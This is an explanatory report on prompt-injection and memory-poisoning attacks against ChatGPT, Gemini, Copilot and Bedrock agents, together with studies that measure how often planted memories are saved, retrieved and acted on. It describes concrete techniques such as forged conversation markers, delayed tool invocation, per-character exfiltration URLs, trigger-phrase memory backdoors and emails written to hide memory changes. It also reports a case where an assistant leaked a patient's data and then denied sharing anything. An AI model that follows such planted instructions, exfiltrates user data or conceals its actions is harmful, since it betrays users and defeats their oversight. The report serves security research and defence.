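In the Copilot and Comet attacks, the link only delivered the prompt, and the harm also required a session with access to private data and a way to send it out. A user with no connected mailbox would have lost less, and a stricter check on outgoing addresses would have stopped most of these leaks even if the assistant had followed the prompt.

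### Custom GPTs and shared conversations as carriers

A shared conversation instead places the planted text in earlier turns, some of them apparently from the assistant, and a recipient who continues it adds their own message below. This is a concern because, in Tenable's conversation injection, ChatGPT followed an instruction that appeared in its own earlier reply. In a custom GPT, the builder's instructions load before the conversation begins, and users do not normally see them.

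In March 2026, the security company Check Point published *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, which describes a hidden path to the internet from the closed-off environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt, or a custom GPT whose builder had planted the instruction, could use this path to leak a user's messages and files. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* recounts how the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and asked for guidance, the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. When asked, the assistant said it had shared nothing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026, and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

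After a user chose to open the doctor GPT, it sent the user's data to an outside server. Check Point then showed that one ChatGPT account could send commands to another.

### Check Point's channel between accounts

Check Point Research's *AI Research* page lists Alexey Bukhteyev's report on this channel, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, as published on September 8, 2026. ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* describes the architecture in more detail than any other press coverage.

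For some tasks, ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed-off environment that keeps each user's programs and files separate from other users'. The containers had no direct internet access and could not contact each other. But code often needs software packages, so OpenAI let all the containers reach an internal package service that ran on JFrog Artifactory.

Artifactory can attach properties to the files it stores, which are name-value pairs that normally hold information about the file. Containers needed read access to Artifactory to fetch packages, but their credentials also let them write certain properties. Check Point tested this by writing a value onto a stored file from one account, then reading it from a second account. Each container already held the credentials it needed, so the researchers did not have to steal a password or gain extra privileges.

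An attack through this channel had five steps:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's session. The victim may paste a prompt that contains it, continue a shared conversation or use a custom GPT.
2. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT works on the answer and also starts a hidden task, which checks an agreed property in the package service.
3. From a different account, the attacker's container writes a command into that property.
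4. The victim's session reads the command and carries it out with its own tools and permissions.
5. The session writes the result into another property, where the attacker's container collects it.

In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally while also reading data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passing it to the attacker's account. The answer contained no trace of this. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail. An attentive user could therefore have noticed the theft but not prevented it.

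An attacker could not read the mail of just any ChatGPT user, because the planted instruction first had to reach that user's session. With a shared conversation, the victim had to open it and then send a message, as CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) explains. The attacker could take only what the victim's connected apps and granted permissions allowed. Check Point also names Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub as services within reach, but its demonstration used Gmail.

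Check Point found the channel in June 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the channel had stopped working by the time the researchers finished their report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the package service. The shutdown removed the path between accounts, but planted instructions can still reach a session in the same three ways. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point calls the underlying problem "coerced insider" because the attacker persuades an agent that already has access.

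A separate incident also involved Artifactory. In August 2026, OpenAI described internal security tests in which its research agents wrote files to a package service and used it as a message board. ilSoftware.it notes that those agents exploited different weaknesses and did not target any ChatGPT customer's session. In both cases, though, environments that should have been separate could all write to the same service.

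### A shared conversation that ran code

A shared conversation can also carry an attack that does not involve the model's judgement. Mukul Goyal, of the security company Parameter, found one in October 2026 and described it in *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026). Anyone who opened a certain shared conversation while signed in to ChatGPT ran the attacker's code in their own session. The code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server.

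The attack combined two ordinary ChatGPT features. One displays a small web page inside a chat, in a restricted frame that cannot read the rest of the site. The other draws interactive graphs using a mathematics library that runs in the main page. The library accepted messages from any frame without checking the sender, so the restricted page could use it to insert new content into the main page. The browser treated that content as part of ChatGPT. ChatGPT also restricted which scripts could run, but it allowed scripts from YouTube, and Goyal found a YouTube address that would return code of the attacker's choosing.

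Goyal's early versions needed the victim to connect a ChatGPT app first. Another version put the malicious page in an attached file, but the shared link then dropped the graph, so nothing received the messages. The final version placed the graph and the page in the same conversation, and the shared link preserved both. In a separate account, the code ran automatically in all three reported attempts, about 4.5 seconds after the page opened.

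OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26 and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers rather low for such a serious problem. The flaw was in the website, much like the cross-site scripting described earlier, so a language model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented it.

### Three roles for a link

The links in these demonstrations play three different roles, though news reports tend to call them all "malicious links". Where someone can intervene depends on the link's role.

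A prompt link carries its instruction in the address itself, so there is no stored page to take down. The link works as long as the assistant accepts it, and the company that runs the assistant can change how such addresses are handled.

A link to a shared conversation contains only an identifier, which opens text stored on the company's servers. The creator or the company can delete the stored conversation, but recipients' copies remain.

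A link or address can also point to a location that stores state, such as the attacker's server in *Reprompt* or a property in OpenAI's package service in Check Point's case. The attacker can change what is stored there after the victim has clicked, so a scan of the original prompt or conversation cannot reveal later commands. Stopping the exchange requires blocking access to that location.

One attack can combine these roles. In the shared-conversation version of Check Point's attack, the link reopened a chat containing an instruction that pointed to the package service. Deleting the chat would have protected people who had not yet opened it, but would not have closed the channel for sessions that already held the instruction.

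### What a working demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that an attack was possible in one product at one time, which is strong evidence against a claim that something cannot happen. Check Point showed that two accounts were not separate by writing a value from one and reading it from the other, and more trials would have added little.

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the attack succeeds, especially when the model has to cooperate. Researchers can reword a prompt until it works and then publish that version. In *Reprompt*, Varonis shows a failed first attempt before the changes that got past Copilot's safeguards. Varonis, Tenable and LayerX do not give success rates, so their results cannot be compared with the rates that Xie and colleagues measured. The researchers also played the victim themselves, so their tests do not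 show how many people would click the link or how many of those would have a mailbox connected.

It is also unclear whether anyone used these attacks before the fixes. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, but it says that a planted memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag. An outside company could easily miss such an attack. Microsoft and OpenAI run the servers, so they are better placed to look for one.

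| Demonstration | Found by | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT sends prompt links automatically | Tenable | OpenAI added protections by July 11, 2025, after an earlier fix failed |
| HackedGPT | Tenable | OpenAI fixed some flaws; several attacks still worked on GPT-5 in November 2025 |
| CometJacking | LayerX | Perplexity marked the August 2025 report "Not Applicable" |
| Reprompt | Varonis | Microsoft patched it before publication |
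| Leak through a custom GPT | Check Point Research | OpenAI fixed it on February 20, 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026, after a report in December 2025 |
| Channel between ChatGPT accounts | Check Point Research | OpenAI decommissioned the package service |
| Code in a shared conversation | Goyal | OpenAI fixed it on October 26, 2026 |

Most of the specific attacks in the table no longer work. Security researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, so a list of public demonstrations consists largely of fixed vulnerabilities and cannot show how many remain unfixed. The wait can be long, as when Microsoft patched CoSnitch about eight months after Varonis reported it. An announced fix may also be incomplete, as Tenable found when it retested ChatGPT in May 2025.

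Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming results. The affected vendors' patches are good evidence that the flaws were real, but not that many users were at risk. The recurrence of similar flaws is better evidence of current exposure than any single case. Varonis reported three one-click attacks on Copilot in 2026, and the later two worked despite Microsoft's existing safeguards, so more may follow.

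## Demonstrations with web pages, files and emails

An outsider's text can also enter memory without the user clicking a crafted link. Since 2024, researchers have shown on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's agent platform that this can happen when the user just asks for a summary of a document or web page.

### The first attacks on ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024. In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to the company that outside text could be used to write to ChatGPT's memory. He describes three ways to do this in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

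The first demonstration used a Google Doc that the user brought into a chat from a connected drive. ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. The second demonstration, which also worked, used an image that the user uploaded and asked ChatGPT to analyse.

The third route, a web page, failed at first because ChatGPT read the page but did not call its memory tool. Rehberger suspected a hard control that switched the tool off once outside content had entered the chat. He then tried a page that asked for a picture as well as a memory. ChatGPT often made pictures when asked, and two or three times it did both. He concluded that the protection probably lay only in how the model responded, so different wording could get around it. *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, a follow-up published by Embrace The Red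 the same year, reports that fairly simple instructions on web pages added and deleted memories nearly every time, but it gives no count of trials.

One document could plant dozens of memories, and a single memory could disable the assistant. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a planted memory worded as the user's preference to get the same false maintenance message in reply to every question. ChatGPT then refused every request in every new chat until the user found and deleted the memory.

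OpenAI closed the May report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because an attacker who adds to or erases a user's stored data damages its integrity, regardless of the model's role.

### SpAIware

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024, combined the memory flaw with an older one. Rehberger had told OpenAI in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through image addresses, the method Tenable later used. In December 2023, OpenAI added a check on these addresses, but it ran on the user's device and only in the web version. The new macOS and Android apps shipped without it.

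The user of the macOS app only had to open a malicious page or document through ChatGPT. It caused ChatGPT to save to its memory an instruction to attach the conversation to the address of an image, which could be invisible, on the attacker's server. ChatGPT then sent the attacker the user's messages and its own replies in all later conversations. Without memory, the leak would have ended with the chat in which the user opened the page or document.

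Rehberger sent OpenAI a full demonstration in June. The original payload stopped working some time in July, and he found another that worked. In September, OpenAI released a fix in version 1.2024.247 of the app. The fix closed the leak through images, but a web page or document could still make ChatGPT save any memory. In May 2025, Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reported that this was still possible.

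### A memory that waits for the user's reply

Google gave Gemini a memory too, at first only for Gemini Advanced subscribers. Gemini would generally not use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In February 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed a way around this restriction.

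The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini add two things to the summary: an instruction to save false details about the user if they replied with certain common words, and a friendly closing question offering to tell them more about Einstein. Gemini saved nothing until the user answered the question. It then called the memory tool and stored the false details, including that the user was 102 years old. When later asked the user's age, it answered 102.

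Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation, and it defeats any rule that lets an assistant save a memory only when the user initiates it. Such a rule checks which message triggered the save. Here it was a plain "yes" from the real user, sent in a turn with no document attached, so the check passes. But the user was only accepting an offer to hear about Einstein, and everything Gemini stored came from the document, through the summary in the previous turn. "No" was also a trigger word, so declining the offer would have triggered the save too.

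A rule that could stop this attack would have to depend on where the saved text came from as well as who spoke last. Rehberger suggests asking the user to confirm before any sensitive tool runs in a conversation that contains untrusted content. The confirmation request would need to show the text of the proposed memory, since a user who has just said yes to one question may say yes to the next. MPBench includes the same kind of attack under the name conditional command insertion.

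Rehberger reported the memory flaw to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique, delayed tool invocation. Google rated the flaw low in both likelihood and impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. The likelihood rating is easier to defend than the impact rating, because the user has to upload a hostile document and then continue the conversation. According to Techzine, Google had dealt with earlier attacks of this type by restricting how Gemini displayed links. This blocked the known way to send data out, but Google took no further steps against delayed tool invocation.

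### Unit 42's travel assistant

In the ChatGPT and Gemini attacks, the model called a tool to save a memory. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, the application itself writes to memory at the end of every session. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how a web page can exploit that step.

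Royce Lu and Jay Chen, who wrote the report, built a travel chatbot that could book, look up and cancel trips and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's standard prompts. Each user had a separate memory, so an attack on one user could not spread to others through memory. They left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, switched off.

When a session closes or times out, Bedrock sends the conversation to a model with instructions to summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions. Amazon's standard prompt also includes an instruction not to forget any detail. Bedrock stores the summary for up to 365 days, depending on the developer's settings, and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

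The attack began when the victim gave the chatbot a link to a guide to five American national parks and their nearest airports. The page's code contained a payload that a browser would not display. The chatbot read the page and answered the victim's question about the parks normally, because Lu and Chen had written the payload for the summarising model.

Bedrock marks where the conversation starts and ends in the summarising prompt, and everything between the markers is material to summarise. That includes the text of any page the chatbot has read, which was the only part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The payload contained forged copies of the markers, which divided the page into three parts:

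1. The first part held the harmless guide and ended with a false end marker, so the conversation seemed to be over.
2. The second part held the attacker's instructions. It now appeared to lie outside the conversation, where the model would expect to find orders about how to write the summary.
3. The third part opened a false new conversation, in which an invented user and assistant discussed the same instructions. This gave the model a second reason to include them.

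The resulting summary listed the victim's real goals and the chatbot's real actions, followed by the attacker's instructions under an invented topic, "validation goal". Bedrock saved the whole summary to memory.

Several days later in the scenario, the victim returned to book another trip. The planted instructions were now among the system instructions, and the agent included the attacker's steps in its plan. The agent completed the booking, which was all the victim saw, but it also put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with its page-reading tool.

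Amazon reviewed the work before publication and said that customers can easily reduce the risk with existing Bedrock features, particularly the prompt-attack policy in Guardrails. Unit 42 agrees that this would stop the specific attack, and says that the problem lies in language models generally, not in Bedrock. Its report does not include a run with Guardrails switched on. Unit 42 also recommends Bedrock's standard pre-processing prompt, which is used to have a model check whether the user's input is safe. That seems less well suited to this attack, because the user's input was an ordinary request to read a link and the payload arrived later, in the page-reading tool's result.

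### ZombieAgent

By autumn 2025, OpenAI had limited how ChatGPT's memory could interact with external services and websites. A chat that had used a connected service such as Gmail could not use memory afterward, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from a saved memory. *ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware on January 8, 2026, bypassed both restrictions.

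The attack required a user who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT to share a malicious file with it once. Instructions in the file caused ChatGPT to save two rules. The first was to look for an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the email's instructions. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

The first barrier applied in only one direction. ChatGPT could not go from Gmail to memory, but it could read its memory at the start of a chat and then open Gmail, as the planted rule instructed. The second barrier did not apply because the web addresses were in the email, not in the rule. An attacker could therefore presumably change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject, without changing the entry in memory.

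The email contained instructions for sending data out. ChatGPT no longer added data to web addresses, so Radware supplied complete addresses that each stood for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by requesting them in order, much as Tenable had done with Bing's redirects. To keep the characters in order, Radware made a separate address for each character at each position. With 26 letters and 10 digits, a block of 10 characters takes 360 addresses, plus some for spaces. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so security software on the user's computer would have had nothing to block.

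From then on, ChatGPT leaked data before answering each message, including in new chats. Radware also altered a user's medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which leaked no data but led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice.

A separate version of the attack, which did not use memory, could spread from one mailbox to another. An email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's recent mail and send them to Radware's server, which then emailed the same message to each address. The attack continued only if a recipient had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and asked ChatGPT to do something with it. Such an email could reach many people in a company where most staff do this, but Radware gives no figures for how far it spread.

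Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced them within four days. OpenAI fixed them on December 16, almost twelve weeks after the report. SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for the fix.

### Whether the user could have noticed

| Case | What the user did | When the memory changed | Visible sign |
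|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 (including SpAIware) | Opened a document, image or web page in a chat | While ChatGPT was replying | A "Memory updated" label on the reply |
| Gemini, 2025 | Asked for a summary, then answered a question | After the user's answer | The condition in the summary, then a notice with a link to the saved details |
| Bedrock, 2025 | Gave the chatbot a link | After the session had ended | None in the chat |
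| ZombieAgent, 2025 | Shared a file | While ChatGPT was handling the file | Radware does not describe one |

Gemini's user had the best chance of noticing the attack, because a close reader could see the planted condition in the summary before the memory changed. ChatGPT showed a label only after saving the memory, and users had to click on it to learn what had changed. An entry about a favourite biscuit might not worry anyone, but a user who had only asked for a summary had good reason to wonder why there was a new memory.

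The Bedrock user could not have noticed the change, however attentive, because the summarising model wrote the memory after the conversation ended and the earlier reply was a correct answer about national parks. Bedrock can log every prompt and response and record what the agent does with its memory, so the developer could have found the change, but only if someone had read those records before the user came back.

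Users are even less likely to notice an attack when an agent works unattended. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes emails that make an agent change its memory files without telling the user. If the agent checks the mailbox on a schedule, the user may have no reply to read.

ChatGPT has also moved away from the design that made the 2024 label useful. When Rehberger examined it in May 2025, a newer feature was building a profile of the user from past chats, which users could neither inspect nor edit. They can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, although OpenAI warns that the summary may leave details out. The background process described earlier now writes much of what ChatGPT remembers, so no single reply marks when a memory changes. ChatGPT may instead list sources below an answer, such as a saved memory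 or a connected email that helped shape it. This gives the user a chance to catch a false memory when ChatGPT uses it, possibly months after it was saved.

### What the companies fixed

OpenAI has mostly closed the routes by which data leaves, through repeated fixes. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack that worked after the SpAIware fix. It leaked saved memories and recent chats through windows.net, a Microsoft domain that OpenAI's check treated as safe, where anyone can rent storage and read the log of incoming requests. Rehberger reported the gap in October 2024, and it was still open when he wrote the post. He dates further protections to around August 2025.

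In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* set out a stricter test. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if OpenAI's own web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address publicly. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. An address containing private data would almost never pass. An attacker could still spell out the data using indexed pages that each stand for a single character, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that any fair-sized website already has the 36 pages needed. Rehberger nevertheless calls the change a significant improvement, and suggests that ChatGPT should also refuse to visit the same address twice in a session.

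None of this prevents the original write to memory. OpenAI says that passing its test does not make a page's content trustworthy, and Tenable still planted a memory in ChatGPT in work published in November 2025. Radware's timeline lists a fix for ZombieAgent but not what it changed, so OpenAI may have blocked the write, the step from memory to Gmail or only the leak. ChatGPT's memory can now draw on connected apps such as Gmail, which makes the separation between memory and connected services less clear. Rehberger's post lists no fix for Gemini, and on Bedrock each developer has to switch the protection on.

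The companies' preference for blocking outgoing data makes some sense, because a program can check a web address against a list but can't use a list to check whether a user is really 102 years old. However, blocking outgoing data doesn't protect the patient whose stored medical history is wrong, because that attack doesn't send data anywhere.

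## Experiments on whether planted memories are written, retrieved and used

To find out how often memory poisoning works, researchers run hundreds of cases against several models and record where each attempt fails. Counting only the memories that an agent saves can greatly overstate an attack's success. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier attack called MINJA on an agent that answers financial questions. The agent's memory system stored 98% of the planted texts, but searches mostly returned other entries, and the agent gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the later test questions.

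### Three rates

Pulipaka and colleagues measure each stage separately:

- The injection rate is the share of all attempts that leave a memory with the attacker's intended meaning in the store.
- The retrieval rate is the share of those saved memories that the system returns in a later session.
- The adversarial usage rate is the share of later sessions in which the assistant's behaviour reflects the planted memory, counting only sessions where that memory was in the context window.

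Each rate is calculated only over the attempts that succeeded at the previous stage, so the overall success rate is again the product of the three. Not all researchers divide the stages this way. In MPBench, for example, "retrieval success" covers both retrieval and use.

### The sleeper-memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in May 2026. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the planted memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker controls only a document and knows nothing about the system prompt or the memory software.

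The first part of the study has 700 test cases, each pairing an ordinary document with a memory that the attacker wants saved. The documents come from 15 sources, including court decisions, patents, computer code, tweets, company earnings calls and Wikipedia pages. In 500 cases, the memory would change how the assistant talks to the user. Examples include false records that the user has type 2 diabetes or supports a flat tax. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does. One such memory would raise the threshold for a security alarm from 5 failed logins to 50, and another would send a shop's backups to an outside server.

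The researchers ran these cases with two memory setups. One used the model's own memory tool, as in ChatGPT, and the other used a separate memory manager based on Mem0's published instructions. The manager receives the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so a planted claim reaches it only if the assistant repeats the claim.

The second part has 400 tests run in later sessions, half for each type of memory. The behaviour tests are conversations of three to six turns. In the action tests, an agent gets a task in a simulated workspace, built with OpenClaw, that contains files, a user profile and a memory file. The subject of the user's request is related to the planted memory in half of the 400 tests and unrelated in the rest.

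### Finding a reusable payload

The attack uses one payload template for every document and target memory. To find it, Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model propose a template, then tested it in a few documents on a small model that stood in for the victim. The proposing model read the replies, explained the failures (for instance, that the stand-in had treated the planted text as part of the document) and revised the template. About 200 rounds produced 30 templates that worked. The researchers chose the final one by testing these on two older Claude models, so none of the six models in the main experiment was used to develop it. The practice cases contained only behaviour memories, which may be one reason the template did worse with agent actions.

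A second search reworded the target memory to make retrieval more likely. Many memory systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the memories whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's request. An attacker who can guess the kind of question a user will ask can score a wording m by its average similarity to n sample questions:

score(m) = (1/n) × [cos(e(m), e(q₁)) + … + cos(e(m), e(qₙ))]

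Here e(m) is the embedding of the memory, e(q₁) is the embedding of the first sample question, and cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A language model proposed up to 100 rewordings of each memory, and another check discarded those that changed the meaning. The selected rewordings tend to contain many near-synonyms. For example, a short statement that the user finds a game shop's refund policy confusing was expanded to include difficulty navigating the policy and complaints about rejected requests, so it resembled more of the questions a user might ask about refunds.

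### What the models saved

| Model | Own tool: behaviour | Own tool: agent actions | Separate manager: behaviour | Separate manager: agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
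| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

These injection rates were measured without the defences that the researchers also tested. For every model, they were lower with a separate manager, as one would expect when the claim has to get past two models instead of one. (One passage in the paper gives DeepSeek's first figure as 82.2%, which would make it an exception.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest to poison, especially with memories about agent actions. When it used its own memory tool and saved nothing, it openly refused or warned the user about the planted text in 42% of behaviour cases and 61% of action cases. When the other models saved nothing, they usually just answered the question, so the user never learned that the document was hostile.

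A cruder attack, an unoptimised fake user review, shows that the payload matters much more for some models than for others. With the models' own memory tools, it planted about 3% to 4% of behaviour memories in the two GPT models and none in Sonnet, but 62% in Gemini and 79% in DeepSeek. A smaller test compared wordings on 30 cases. GPT-5.4 saved 97.5% of memories when the payload included a direct request to save them, but 8.3% when it only mentioned the fact in passing. Hermes often saved plausible facts without such a request, probably because of its standing policy to save whatever seems useful.

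### From a saved memory to changed behaviour

Pulipaka and colleagues describe the range 60–89% in their abstract as how often a retrieved memory led an agent to do what the attacker wanted, but in their introduction as how often agents retrieved planted memories. Their detailed results match the abstract. When the agent's task was related to the planted memory, the retrieval rate was between 94% and 98%, and the adversarial usage rate ranged from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

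Even the correct reading excludes attempts that failed earlier. The researchers also followed the same planted memories from the document to the later session for five of the six models, all except DeepSeek. The next table covers only related requests, and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Behaviour: saved | Retrieved, if saved | Used, if retrieved | All three | Actions: saved | Retrieved, if saved | Used, if retrieved | All three |
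|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

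GPT-5.4 saved far more planted memories than Sonnet, but the overall attack succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 because it tended to ignore those memories when answering. Comparing injection rates alone would therefore misidentify the safer model. For agent actions, the models differed most in how often they saved the planted memories. Sonnet saved only three in 100 related cases, but acted on all three.

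The attack rarely succeeded when requests were unrelated. GPT-5.5 saved the planted behaviour memory in all of these cases, but the memory never affected the later conversation. Across the five models, the full attack succeeded in at most 1% of unrelated behaviour tests and 5% of unrelated action tests.

Part of this protection came from the model that selected memories, which rarely chose an irrelevant one. A system that always returns a fixed number of the closest matches has no such filter. When the researchers used embeddings to pick 5 memories from a pool of 40 to 60, the system returned the planted action memory in 98% or 99% of unrelated tasks. From these tests they estimate an overall success rate for Gemini of up to 27.5% on unrelated tasks. That estimate is probably much too high, because it uses a usage rate based on about 12 memories that the selecting model had retrieved as relevant.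 When the researchers put every memory into Gemini's context window, where retrieval cannot fail, the measured rate was 7%.

Pulipaka and colleagues argue that models use a planted memory when it looks like helpful context. For example, a model treats a false medical condition as a constraint on its answer, or an upload address as part of the user's usual workflow. The model can then follow the memory and still seem to be doing what the user asked. Memories designed to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in the context window, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind. This may be because many tasks normally involve sending a file somewhere.

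### Changes that help one stage and hurt another

An attacker who improves the planted text for one stage can make it worse for another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this by testing four existing attacks on four memory systems in 100 cases. One of the attacks, Sleeper, brings the planted text closer to likely questions, as in the rewording search above.

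The memory systems saved the attackers' content 59.4% of the time before attackers tuned it for retrieval and 47.3% afterward, since the added phrases made the important part easier to lose. The memory writer, which rewords and shortens what it saves, also undid some of the tuning. Later searches found the text in 93.1% of cases when the researchers put the original straight into the store, and in 77.9% when it went through the writer first. Experiments that insert a finished memory by hand can therefore make retrieval look easier than it is. Pulipaka and colleagues reduced this problem in their later-session tests by using memories that models had already reworded.

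Zang and colleagues then built an attack, PipePoison, that scores all three stages together. The attacker runs local copies of common agent and memory software, sees which stage is blocking the attack and adjusts the text to get past it. The attacker runs several different systems at once so that the text isn't tailored to only one of them. The local store also contains harmless memories on the same subject, so the planted one has to compete for retrieval. The attacker knows the general subject of the later question but not its wording.

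Across 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, PipePoison succeeded 19.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier attack. On combinations not used to develop it, the margin was 16 points. Against eight defences, it succeeded in 41% to 66% of cases. Zang and colleagues measure success over the whole attack and call this the "attack utilization rate" (AUR). Pulipaka and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the narrower adversarial usage rate, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The size of PipePoison's lead also depends on how well the researchers adapted the older attacks, some of which were designed for other settings. The finding that the stages interfere is more reliable because it is based on comparing each attack with itself.

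### A memory that waits for a trigger

Wang and colleagues study a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger phrase. The attacker wants the agent to retrieve the planted memory whenever the phrase appears and to ignore the memory otherwise, so that ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor.

Memory writers are a serious obstacle to this kind of attack. Earlier methods often put the trigger next to the payload without connecting them. A writer may drop the trigger as noise, reword it so that it no longer matches, or save the two as separate memories, in which case a later search can find the harmless trigger without the payload. This helps explain why AgentPoison, an older attack, got its text into Mem0 in 57% of attempts on a personal assistant but changed only 2% of the answers.

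In a control test, the researchers planted the false information without any trigger. The three memory systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts but never retrieved it for later test questions. This was partly due to the test's design, since nothing connected the false information to the questions. Even so, measuring only the injection rate would have made this harmless attack look nearly perfect.

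MemPoison, the new attack, joins the trigger and the payload in a single statement so that a writer is more likely to keep them together. The trigger resembles a name because writers tend to copy names exactly. The researchers also tuned it so that texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary memories. They tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 harmless memories and one planted memory. On the three memory systems, between 77% and 95% of requests containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer. In another test, with seven language models, the rate ranged from 82% to 95%. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an unpoisoned agent.

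These high rates occur only when the later request contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a web page the user asks about, or choose a phrase the user is likely to type. The experiments planted the memory through a single turn of conversation with the agent. This is closer to an attacker talking directly to a workplace assistant whose memory many people share than to a private assistant reading a stranger's document.

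### One email and no second chance

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, describe MemGhost, the email attack that The Hacker News reported on. To count an attack as successful, they also require that the agent's reply not reveal it. An agent that announces a new memory gives the user a chance to delete it.

The attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback, so Zhang and colleagues trained a language model beforehand to write such emails. The model learned first from examples that had worked on a local stand-in agent, and then by trial and error. Emails scored higher if they changed the agent's memory and left no sign in the reply. They scored lower if the memory was stored where the agent has to search for it than if it was stored in a file that loads in every session.

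They tested the emails on WhisperBench, their own benchmark of 108 cases, which uses a real mail server and mixes the hostile email with harmless ones. They trained on 52 cases and reported results on the other 56. In the foreground tests, a user asks the agent to check the inbox. In the background tests, the agent checks it on a schedule while the user is away.

| Model | Foreground: saved | Foreground: hidden from the user | Foreground: full success | Background: full success |
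|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 78.6% |
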